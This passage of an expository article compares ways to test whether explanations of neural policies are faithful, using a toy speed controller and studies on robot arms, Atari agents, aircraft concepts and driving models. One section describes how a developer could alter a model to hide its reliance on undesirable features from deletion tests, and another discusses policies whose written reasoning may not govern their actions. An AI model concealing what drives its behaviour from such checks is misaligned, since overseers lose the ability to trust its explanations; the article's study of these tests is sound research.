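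Deleting components in pairs can miss redundancy among larger groups. If any one of three rules is enough to keep the car braking, deleting one or two of them changes nothing, so every pairwise interaction is zero.

#### Freezing the rest

To check whether later components are compensating for the deletion, the tester can repeat it while holding those components at their values from the intact run. This corresponds to Halpern's idea of holding other facts fixed, and it takes one run to record the values and one to test. When Gong and colleagues froze the eight backups after deleting the three main heads, the preference for the right name fell by a further 0.57.

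In the controller, freezing leaves rules 2 and 3 at 0.4 and 0.1, so deleting rule 1 changes the action to −0.7, an effect of 1.00 instead of the 0.30 measured without freezing. The car still brakes because rule 2 was already supporting the same action, so freezing removes compensation but not overdetermination. A drawback of freezing every later component is that it also blocks whatever the deleted component normally does through them.

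#### Averaging over coalitions

With Shapley values, the tester doesn't have to choose a group of components, because each component's effect is averaged over every order of adding them. Each order starts with no rules, which leaves nothing to renormalise, so the tester has to choose a starting action, here 0.

Rule 1 changes the action by −2.0 in the two orders where it comes first. It changes it by 0 when it follows only rule 2, by −2.5 when it follows only rule 3, and by −0.3 in the two orders where it comes last. Its Shapley value is

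$$\phi_1 = \frac{2(-2.0) + 0 - 2.5 + 2(-0.3)}{6} = -1.18.$$

Rules 2 and 3 get −1.13 and +0.62, and the three values add up to the action, −1.7. Both braking rules now look important. But computing exact values requires running the policy with every subset of components, and even an estimate from 1,000 random orders of 100 components takes about 100,000 runs per state.

The credit also depends on how finely the explanation divides the policy. If we merge rules 1 and 2 into one rule with an activity of 0.9, the merged rule gets −2.35, about twice what either gets alone. A cause spread over ten near-copies could look minor in each. The credit also changes with the starting action. If we start from −0.5 instead of 0, rule 1 gets −1.02.

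In *MCIR*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem for correlated inputs and propose scoring each input only by the information it adds beyond its close neighbours. That score is zero for exact duplicates, so, like a single deletion, it can miss duplicated inputs that the policy relies on.

### Keeping only the named components

A sufficiency test reverses the deletion. The tester keeps the named set $K$, deletes everything else and measures how far the action is from the original:

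$$E(K) = d\big(\pi(s), \pi_K(s)\big).$$

A small error means the named components are nearly enough by themselves. The test takes one run per state. Rule 1 alone gives −2.0, an error of 0.30, while rule 3 alone gives +1.0, an error of 2.70. So rule 1 is enough for hard braking, which its small deletion effect didn't show. But rule 2 alone gives the same result, so the test can't support the claim that rule 1 matters more. With zeroing instead of renormalising, rule 1 alone gives −1.0, an error of 0.70.

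Insertion is a related test in which the tester switches a component on in a state where it is normally off. Mueller recommends using it alongside deletion because they fail in opposite cases:

| Test | Either component is enough | The action needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Delete one | No change | The action stops |
| Insert one alone | The action starts | No change |
| Delete both | The action stops | The action stops |

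Replacing a component's output and restoring it can produce very different rankings of importance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked attention heads by the effect of replacing each head's output in a normal run, and again by the effect of restoring its original output in a run on an altered prompt. On a grammar task in GPT-2 small, the rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.996). On the task with the two names, the correlation was as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. In GPT-2 small, restoring a head that detects repeated words did almost nothing, because such a head matters only when others are active too.

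Passing a sufficiency test doesn't show that a component caused this particular action. Billy's late rock was enough to break the bottle but never touched it. Similarly, a backup that contributed nothing in the original run could reproduce the action perfectly when the tester removes everything else.

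## What a large change does not show

A strange input or general damage to the network can make an action change a lot for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Even if the tester rules out both, the explanation can still be wrong.

### Results that follow from arithmetic

The speed controller's action is a sum, $\pi(s) = \sum_j a_j(s)\, r_j$, so zeroing rule $k$ removes exactly one term:

$$\pi(s) - \pi_{-k}(s) = \sum_j a_j r_j - \sum_{j \neq k} a_j r_j = a_k r_k.$$

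In every state, deleting a rule changes the action by the size of that rule's contribution, so an explanation that ranks the rules by contribution cannot fail the test. Zeroing rule 1 changes the action by 1.20 m/s² because 0.6 × 2.0 is 1.20. Since this can be calculated without running the controller, the test can at most confirm that the contributions were calculated correctly.

Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network is additive, so the test can still be informative. If an explanation lists contributions for 100 components and the measured effects match the list, the match is evidence that the network responds to each component roughly linearly. The test can also fail in an additive policy if the explanation ranks components by activity, as in the modified controller, where the most active rule had the smallest effect. But many networks end in a layer that adds up its weighted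 inputs, and in that layer the match is automatic.

### The name of the component

A large change does not show that a component's label is correct. If someone swaps the labels of rules 1 and 2, the component with an activity of 0.6 is named "the gap is shrinking". The explanation of the braking is then false, but its score is still 1.20, because the formula for $D(s)$ contains no labels, only two actions and the index $k$.

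The difference matters to anyone who uses the explanation. If the car ahead is close but moving at the same speed, a passenger who believes the false explanation will expect their car to brake much less than it does.

This objection doesn't apply to every explanation. If an explanation names a pedestrian and the tester erases the pedestrian from the image, the name determines what to delete, so swapping names would change the result. But people usually name a component inside a network after looking at states in which it is active. A defender can fairly reply that deletion tests the component's influence and that its name needs a separate test. The tester should then report only that component 1 matters, not what it stands for.

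### Explanations that agree on one component

Here are two explanations of the same braking, as lists of contributions in m/s²:

| | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation A | −1.20 | −0.54 | +0.10 |
| Explanation B | −1.20 | +0.10 | −0.54 |

Rule 1 is the main cause in both explanations, so both score 1.20. But explanation B is wrong about the other two rules, and it includes the rule for accelerating as a cause of the braking.

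Scores that use the whole list can distinguish A from B. The deletion area is 1.30 for A's order and 0.66 for B's. Infidelity, another such score, is the average squared difference between the change that the explanation predicts for each perturbation and the change that occurs. Over the three single deletions, infidelity is 0 for A and 0.27 for B.

Using more scores creates a new problem, because they can conflict. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* proves that for any two of deletion, sufficiency and infidelity, there is a model, an input and a pair of explanations that the two scores rank in opposite orders.

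For example, in the controller that renormalises its weights, deleting rule 3 changes the action by 0.30 and deleting rule 2 changes it by 0.20, so deletion favours an explanation that names rule 3. But keeping only rule 2 gives an error of 0.30 and keeping only rule 3 gives an error of 2.70, so sufficiency favours rule 2. Measuring the signed change would resolve this case, because deleting rule 3 makes the car brake harder. Signs don't resolve every case, though, because the proof also covers signed scores.

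The paper rewrites eight published scores in a common form with three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the responses. It concludes that requiring an explanation to be faithful does not settle these choices. For example, a highlighted region of an image could mean that the output depends on that region or that the region alone is enough to produce the output, and these two claims need different tests.

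Its main example is the notice that a US lender must send to explain why it denied a loan. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the stated reasons by Shapley value. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only when they occur together, while two other factors raise it independently:

| Factor | Shapley value | Effect of correcting it alone |
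|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Heavy use of credit | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Missed payments | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Recent credit inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name missed payments and inquiries. But if the record of heavy credit use is a mistake, the applicant most needs to hear about that, and single deletions would rank it first. Single deletions become the worse method if either of two factors is enough for the whole penalty, because correcting only one then changes nothing.

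The argument is convincing for the explanations it covers, which score or select parts of the input. The claim "Rule 1 is the main cause" is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the car would have braked much less without rule 1, or that rule 1 alone would have produced the braking. The tester should decide which claim to test before choosing a score. This decision does not prevent ordinary measurement errors, such as those caused by a bad replacement value.

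### Explanations and policies made to pass

In 2022, Zhou and Shah proposed searching directly for the explanation with the best deletion score. After such a search, a high score mainly shows that the search worked. DeepFaith, a more recent method mentioned in the paper on disagreement, combines ten faithfulness metrics into one framework for training an explainer. Ten metrics are harder to satisfy by accident than one, but once they have been used to train an explainer, they can't serve as an independent check on it.

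Zhou and Shah's explanations also did well on other measures. This suggests that a fair way to test any optimised explanation is to score it in new states with a measure the search did not use.

A developer could also modify a policy to react strongly to the deletion itself. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2025) cites earlier work that changed a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs to hide its dependence on undesirable features. The same method could create a large deletion effect. If a driving policy learns to release the brakes whenever it sees a black rectangle, blacking out any object will appear to show that the object caused the braking. Random control deletions would expose this, because the policy would release the brakes for those too.

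### Replacing deletion with a surrogate

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion for explanations that describe an image classifier in terms of concepts. They argue that there is no reliable way to remove one concept without affecting others, and that the altered inputs may be unrealistic. Their alternative leaves the input alone and checks whether the explanation can reproduce the model's output. This requires a surrogate, which is a function that computes an output from the explanation. Theirs is a weighted sum. For class $i$,

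$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k \alpha_{i,k}\, c_{i,k},$$

where $c_{i,k}$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is its importance for that class. They compare the result with the model's scores for all classes. They also convert both sets of scores to probabilities and measure the total variation between them.

To check the measure itself, they used explanations whose relative quality they knew. The perfect explanation copied the weights of the classifier's last layer. They then made the importances random, and finally the concepts as well. These are the total variations for their measure, called SURF, and for two earlier surrogates, averaged over ten seeds:

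| Explanation | SURF | ICE | C-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances | 0.862 | 0.000 | 0.865 |
| Random importances and concepts | 0.883 | 0.882 | 0.125 |

Only SURF's error rises at each step. The ICE surrogate does not use the importances, so it does not detect errors in them. C-SHAP trains a small network to turn concepts into outputs, and this approach gave random concepts a much better score than the correct ones.

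Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to score seven methods for finding concepts, with five concepts per class. The error ranged from 0.195 for a sparse autoencoder to 0.932, and they conclude that none of the methods is faithful. They don't give a threshold, so calling 0.195 unfaithful is a matter of judgement. Matching the model's top choice is weak evidence that a surrogate is faithful. Five of the seven surrogates chose the same class as the model for more than 90% of images, but one of these five still had an error of 0.878.

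There is still a good case for deletion. Kumar and Ahuja deliberately left it out of their comparison, so they didn't show that it fails the check with random explanations. In the speed controller, deletion would pass the part of that check about importances, because deleting the rule with the largest contribution has an effect of 1.20, while deleting a rule chosen at random has an average effect of 0.61.

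Their surrogate also applies only to the last layer, whose output is a weighted sum. Unrealistic inputs are a serious problem when parts of the image are deleted, but much less so for deletions directly in a linear layer, which responds to unfamiliar values the same way it responds to familiar ones. The perfect explanation's perfect score also follows from arithmetic, because the surrogate has the same form as the layer.

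The most important reply is that a surrogate can match the output for the wrong reasons. The two controllers described earlier give the same action in every recorded state, although their rules differ. An explanation that lists the second controller's recommendations therefore reproduces every recorded action of the first, and its surrogate error is zero. It predicts that deleting rule 1 from the first controller will change the action by 0.96, but the actual change is 0.06. The deletion test reveals this error, which testing the surrogate only on recorded states would miss.

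### Overriding a component

Deletion gives credit for a large change in any direction. An override is stricter, because the explanation has to predict what will happen:

1. Choose a new value for the component from the range it takes in recorded states.
2. Write down the change in the action that the explanation predicts. If rule 1's activity rises from 0.6 to 0.9, for example, the car should brake harder by 0.60 m/s².
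3. Set the component to the new value, run the policy and record the signed change.
4. Repeat with other values and states, and with control components.
5. Report how often the direction was right and how far the size was off.

The direction of the change adds a lot of information. In the earlier example of a brittle policy, a large change raised the probability that the explanation was faithful only from 50% to 51%. If faithful explanations always get the direction right, and half of the large changes from unfaithful explanations go in the predicted direction, a large change in that direction raises the probability to 68%.

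Experiments with robot instructions show how different the two tests can be. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Encoded but Not in Control*, tested four policies on tasks in which a robot arm has to pick up a named object. In one experiment, they replaced the whole instruction with a random sentence, which amounts to a deletion. In another, they named a different object that was also visible and within reach. These are the results in simulation, in percent:

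| Policy | Success, original instruction | Success, random sentence | Went for the newly named object | Still went for the original object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 98.2 | 64.9 | 13.0 | 86.5 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 98.5 | 52.8 | 1.3 | 96.5 |
| FastWAM | 100.0 | 87.0 | 0.5 | 98.3 |
| LingBot-VA | 99.6 | 49.2 | 1.8 | 96.3 |

Removing the instruction lowers success by 13 to 50 points, but this does not show that the robot reaches for the soup because the instruction says "soup". In the override test, the robot usually reaches for the soup even when the instruction names something else, so that explanation is mostly wrong. On real robots, the two policies that Jiang and colleagues tested went for the newly named object in 10.8% and 4.2% of trials.

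The policies' internal activity encoded the new name, since simple classifiers could recover it, but the name rarely determined which object the robot chose. Some of the damage from the random sentence may come from its unfamiliarity. Replacing only the nouns with random ones left success at 83% to 97%.

An override still can't detect every wrong label. For example, it would miss a swap of the labels of rules 1 and 2, because raising either rule's activity makes the car brake harder, as the false explanation predicts.

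### Swapping in values from another state

An interchange intervention can detect the swapped labels. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, treat an explanation as a small algorithm and ask whether the network and the algorithm respond in the same way to the same swap. The test has five steps:

1. Write the explanation as an algorithm, and match each of its intermediate variables to a component of the policy.
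2. Pick a base state and a source state.
3. Run the policy on the source state and record the component's value. Then run it on the base state with that value in place of the component's own.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm, using the value that the explanation assigns to the variable in the source state.
5. Compare the two outputs, and repeat for many pairs of states.

The share of matching outputs is called the interchange intervention accuracy. For continuous actions, the tester can use the average distance between the two outputs instead.

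Suppose the base state is the usual one, with an action of −1.64 m/s². In the source state, the car ahead is very close but pulling away, so rule 1 has an activity of 0.8 and rule 2 is off. Putting rule 1's value into the base state gives −1.60 − 0.54 + 0.10 = −2.04, as the correct explanation predicts. An explanation that labels rule 1 "the gap is shrinking" implies that the rule's activity in the source state is zero, because the gap there is growing. It therefore predicts an action of −0.44, which is weaker braking than in the base state, but the car actually brakes harder.

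Geiger and colleagues illustrate the test with a network whose weights they set by hand. The input is two pairs of shapes, and the correct answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results. They designed the network so that four neurons handle the first pair and four others handle the second.

If the input is a triangle and a triangle, followed by a triangle and a square, only the first pair matches, so the answer is "false". If the tester swaps in the first four neurons' values from an input whose first pair doesn't match, the answer should become "true", and it does. The network and the algorithm give the same answer for all 6,561 combinations of base and source that the 81 possible inputs allow, and for all 531,441 combinations in which the two groups of neurons take values from different sources.

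Deleting the first four neurons would show that the network uses them, but not that they represent whether the first pair matches. Geiger and colleagues make the same point about deletion in general. In their framework, a deletion corresponds to an algorithm that has a single switch for whether the concept has been erased and no variable for the concept's value.

The accuracy needs a baseline, though, because neurons with no effect would still give the predicted answer 56% of the time. With three equally likely shapes, a pair matches a third of the time, so swapping in a random source changes whether the first pair matches in only four cases out of nine. In the other five, the explanation predicts no change. It is therefore better to report accuracy separately for the cases in which the explanation predicts a change. Searching for neurons that fit the algorithm also raises the accuracy, so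 the final test should use new pairs of states.

A policy with a known mechanism can be used to check how reliable a deletion test is. The tester can write one true explanation and many false ones, with swapped names or wrong signs, and count how many of the false ones pass. Nobody knows this rate for a real policy. The rate from a small handmade policy may not carry over to a large trained one, but a test that fails on the handmade policy is unlikely to work elsewhere.

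### Concepts in an aircraft controller

Policies can also have concepts built into them. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, studied a simulated aircraft that must stay in formation behind another. They added a network to a trained policy that computes four concepts (lead pursuit, lag pursuit, climb and dive) and uses only these to set the pitch and roll commands. Exactly two concepts are present in any state. The four concepts together determine the commands by design, but concepts that should be absent might still influence the commands.

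To find out, Rountree and colleagues compared states that differ in one concept, such as climbing and diving during the same kind of pursuit. They replaced the concepts' internal values with values from the other kind of state and averaged the change in the commands over all orders of replacement. They then calculated how much of the total effect came from the concepts that were present. They ran the same test on a simulated racing car, where one of three concepts is present at a time:

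| Network | Aircraft | Racing car |
|---|---|---|
| New network with extra training | 94.5% | 89.8% |
| New network without extra training | 88.1% | 87.5% |
| Earlier concept network | 50.0% | 33.1% |
| Equal effect from every concept | 50.0% | 33.3% |

The earlier network identified the aircraft concepts for pursuit correctly in 91.2% of cases and those for climbing and diving in 98.2%, but its commands depended no more on the concepts that were present than on those that were absent. An explanation such as "the aircraft is climbing" could therefore describe the situation correctly but explain the commands poorly.

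The extra training penalises effects from absent concepts and encourages the effects of present concepts to add up. If it succeeds, the deletion effects match the contributions, much as they do in the speed controller. Rountree and colleagues measured the shares with a separate procedure that uses none of the training penalties, which is a sensible guard against optimising for the score. But most of the improvement over the earlier network came from the new network's design, which represents an absent concept by a list of numbers close to zero, so that the concept can contribute very little.

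These percentages measure how much a concept's influence varies while its label stays the same, so a concept with a large but constant influence would get no credit. They also describe the new network rather than the original policy it imitates. During lead pursuit with a climb, lead pursuit had 62.8% of the effect and the climb had 32.0%, but each figure had a margin of about 16 points across ten training runs, so it is less clear which of the two mattered more.

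### Changing the object itself

A tester can also check a name by changing the thing it refers to. In the speed controller's usual state, the tester can keep the car ahead at the same distance but set its speed to match the controlled car's, so that the gap stops shrinking. This switches off rule 2, and the braking falls by 0.54 m/s². The explanation would predict a fall of 1.20 m/s² if the labels of rules 1 and 2 were swapped.

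In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) applied this idea to Atari games. They collected 46 claims about game-playing agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence, and found further experimental support for only three. They then tested some explanations of their own with a version of the games that lets researchers edit the state of play. The game redraws the screen after each edit, so the images are more realistic than ones with blurred or blacked-out patches.

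In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. A popular explanation is that agents learn to aim at a tunnel through the bricks, and the saliency map is bright around the tunnel. If the map shows that the agent is aiming there, the bright area should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. But the bright area faded when Atrey and colleagues moved the bricks left and grew brighter when they moved them right.

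In Amidar, a maze game, the saliency maps often highlighted the displayed score. Atrey and colleagues changed this number in four ways, for example by fixing it or making it count down. All four changes reduced the agent's reward by different amounts, but the maps stayed almost the same. The agent clearly responded to the displayed score, and a single deletion could have shown that too, but neither the deletion nor the maps could show how the agent used the number.

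The Breakout experiment tests the saliency map more directly than it tests the agent. Moving the tunnel and measuring where the agent sends the ball would better test whether the agent aims at tunnels. Edits to the world can also change more than the tester intends. For instance, moving a pedestrian closer to a car makes the pedestrian larger in the image and may hide something else.

### Reasoning that a driving policy writes down

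Some driving policies write out their reasons before they plan a path, but they may choose the path in some other way. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* describes an override that would settle whether a policy follows its written reasons. If it does, the car should plan a right turn when the tester changes the written decision from "keep lane" to "turn right".

The paper calls this override impractical as a training objective and uses consistency instead. A second model checks whether the written description fits the scene, whether each step follows from the one before, and whether the planned path fits the text. Compared with training for path accuracy alone, including this model in the reward raised the share of consistent outputs from 43.4% to 61.4% on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany, and raised the average path error by about 4%. The paper notes that consistency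 is necessary for faithful reasoning but doesn't prove it, because a policy could choose its path independently of the text and still write text that matches.

In a further experiment, the researchers used Gemini, a Google model, to paint hazards such as a fire or a falling cyclist into 66 images, then checked whether the reasoning and the planned path responded appropriately. The policy trained for consistency passed both checks, with the response correctly linked to the hazard, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model. The paper calls this a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is about two scenes. Gemini also labelled the training data for the consistency checks and judged the results, so any bias it has could affect all three stages.

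The consistency-trained policy's path responded to the hazard in 21 of the 66 scenes (31.8%), and its written reasoning did so in only 12 (18.2%). So in at least nine scenes, the car changed its path appropriately although its reasoning did not respond to the hazard. Deleting the hazard from those images could change the path a great deal. That would support an explanation that names the hazard, but not the explanation the policy wrote.
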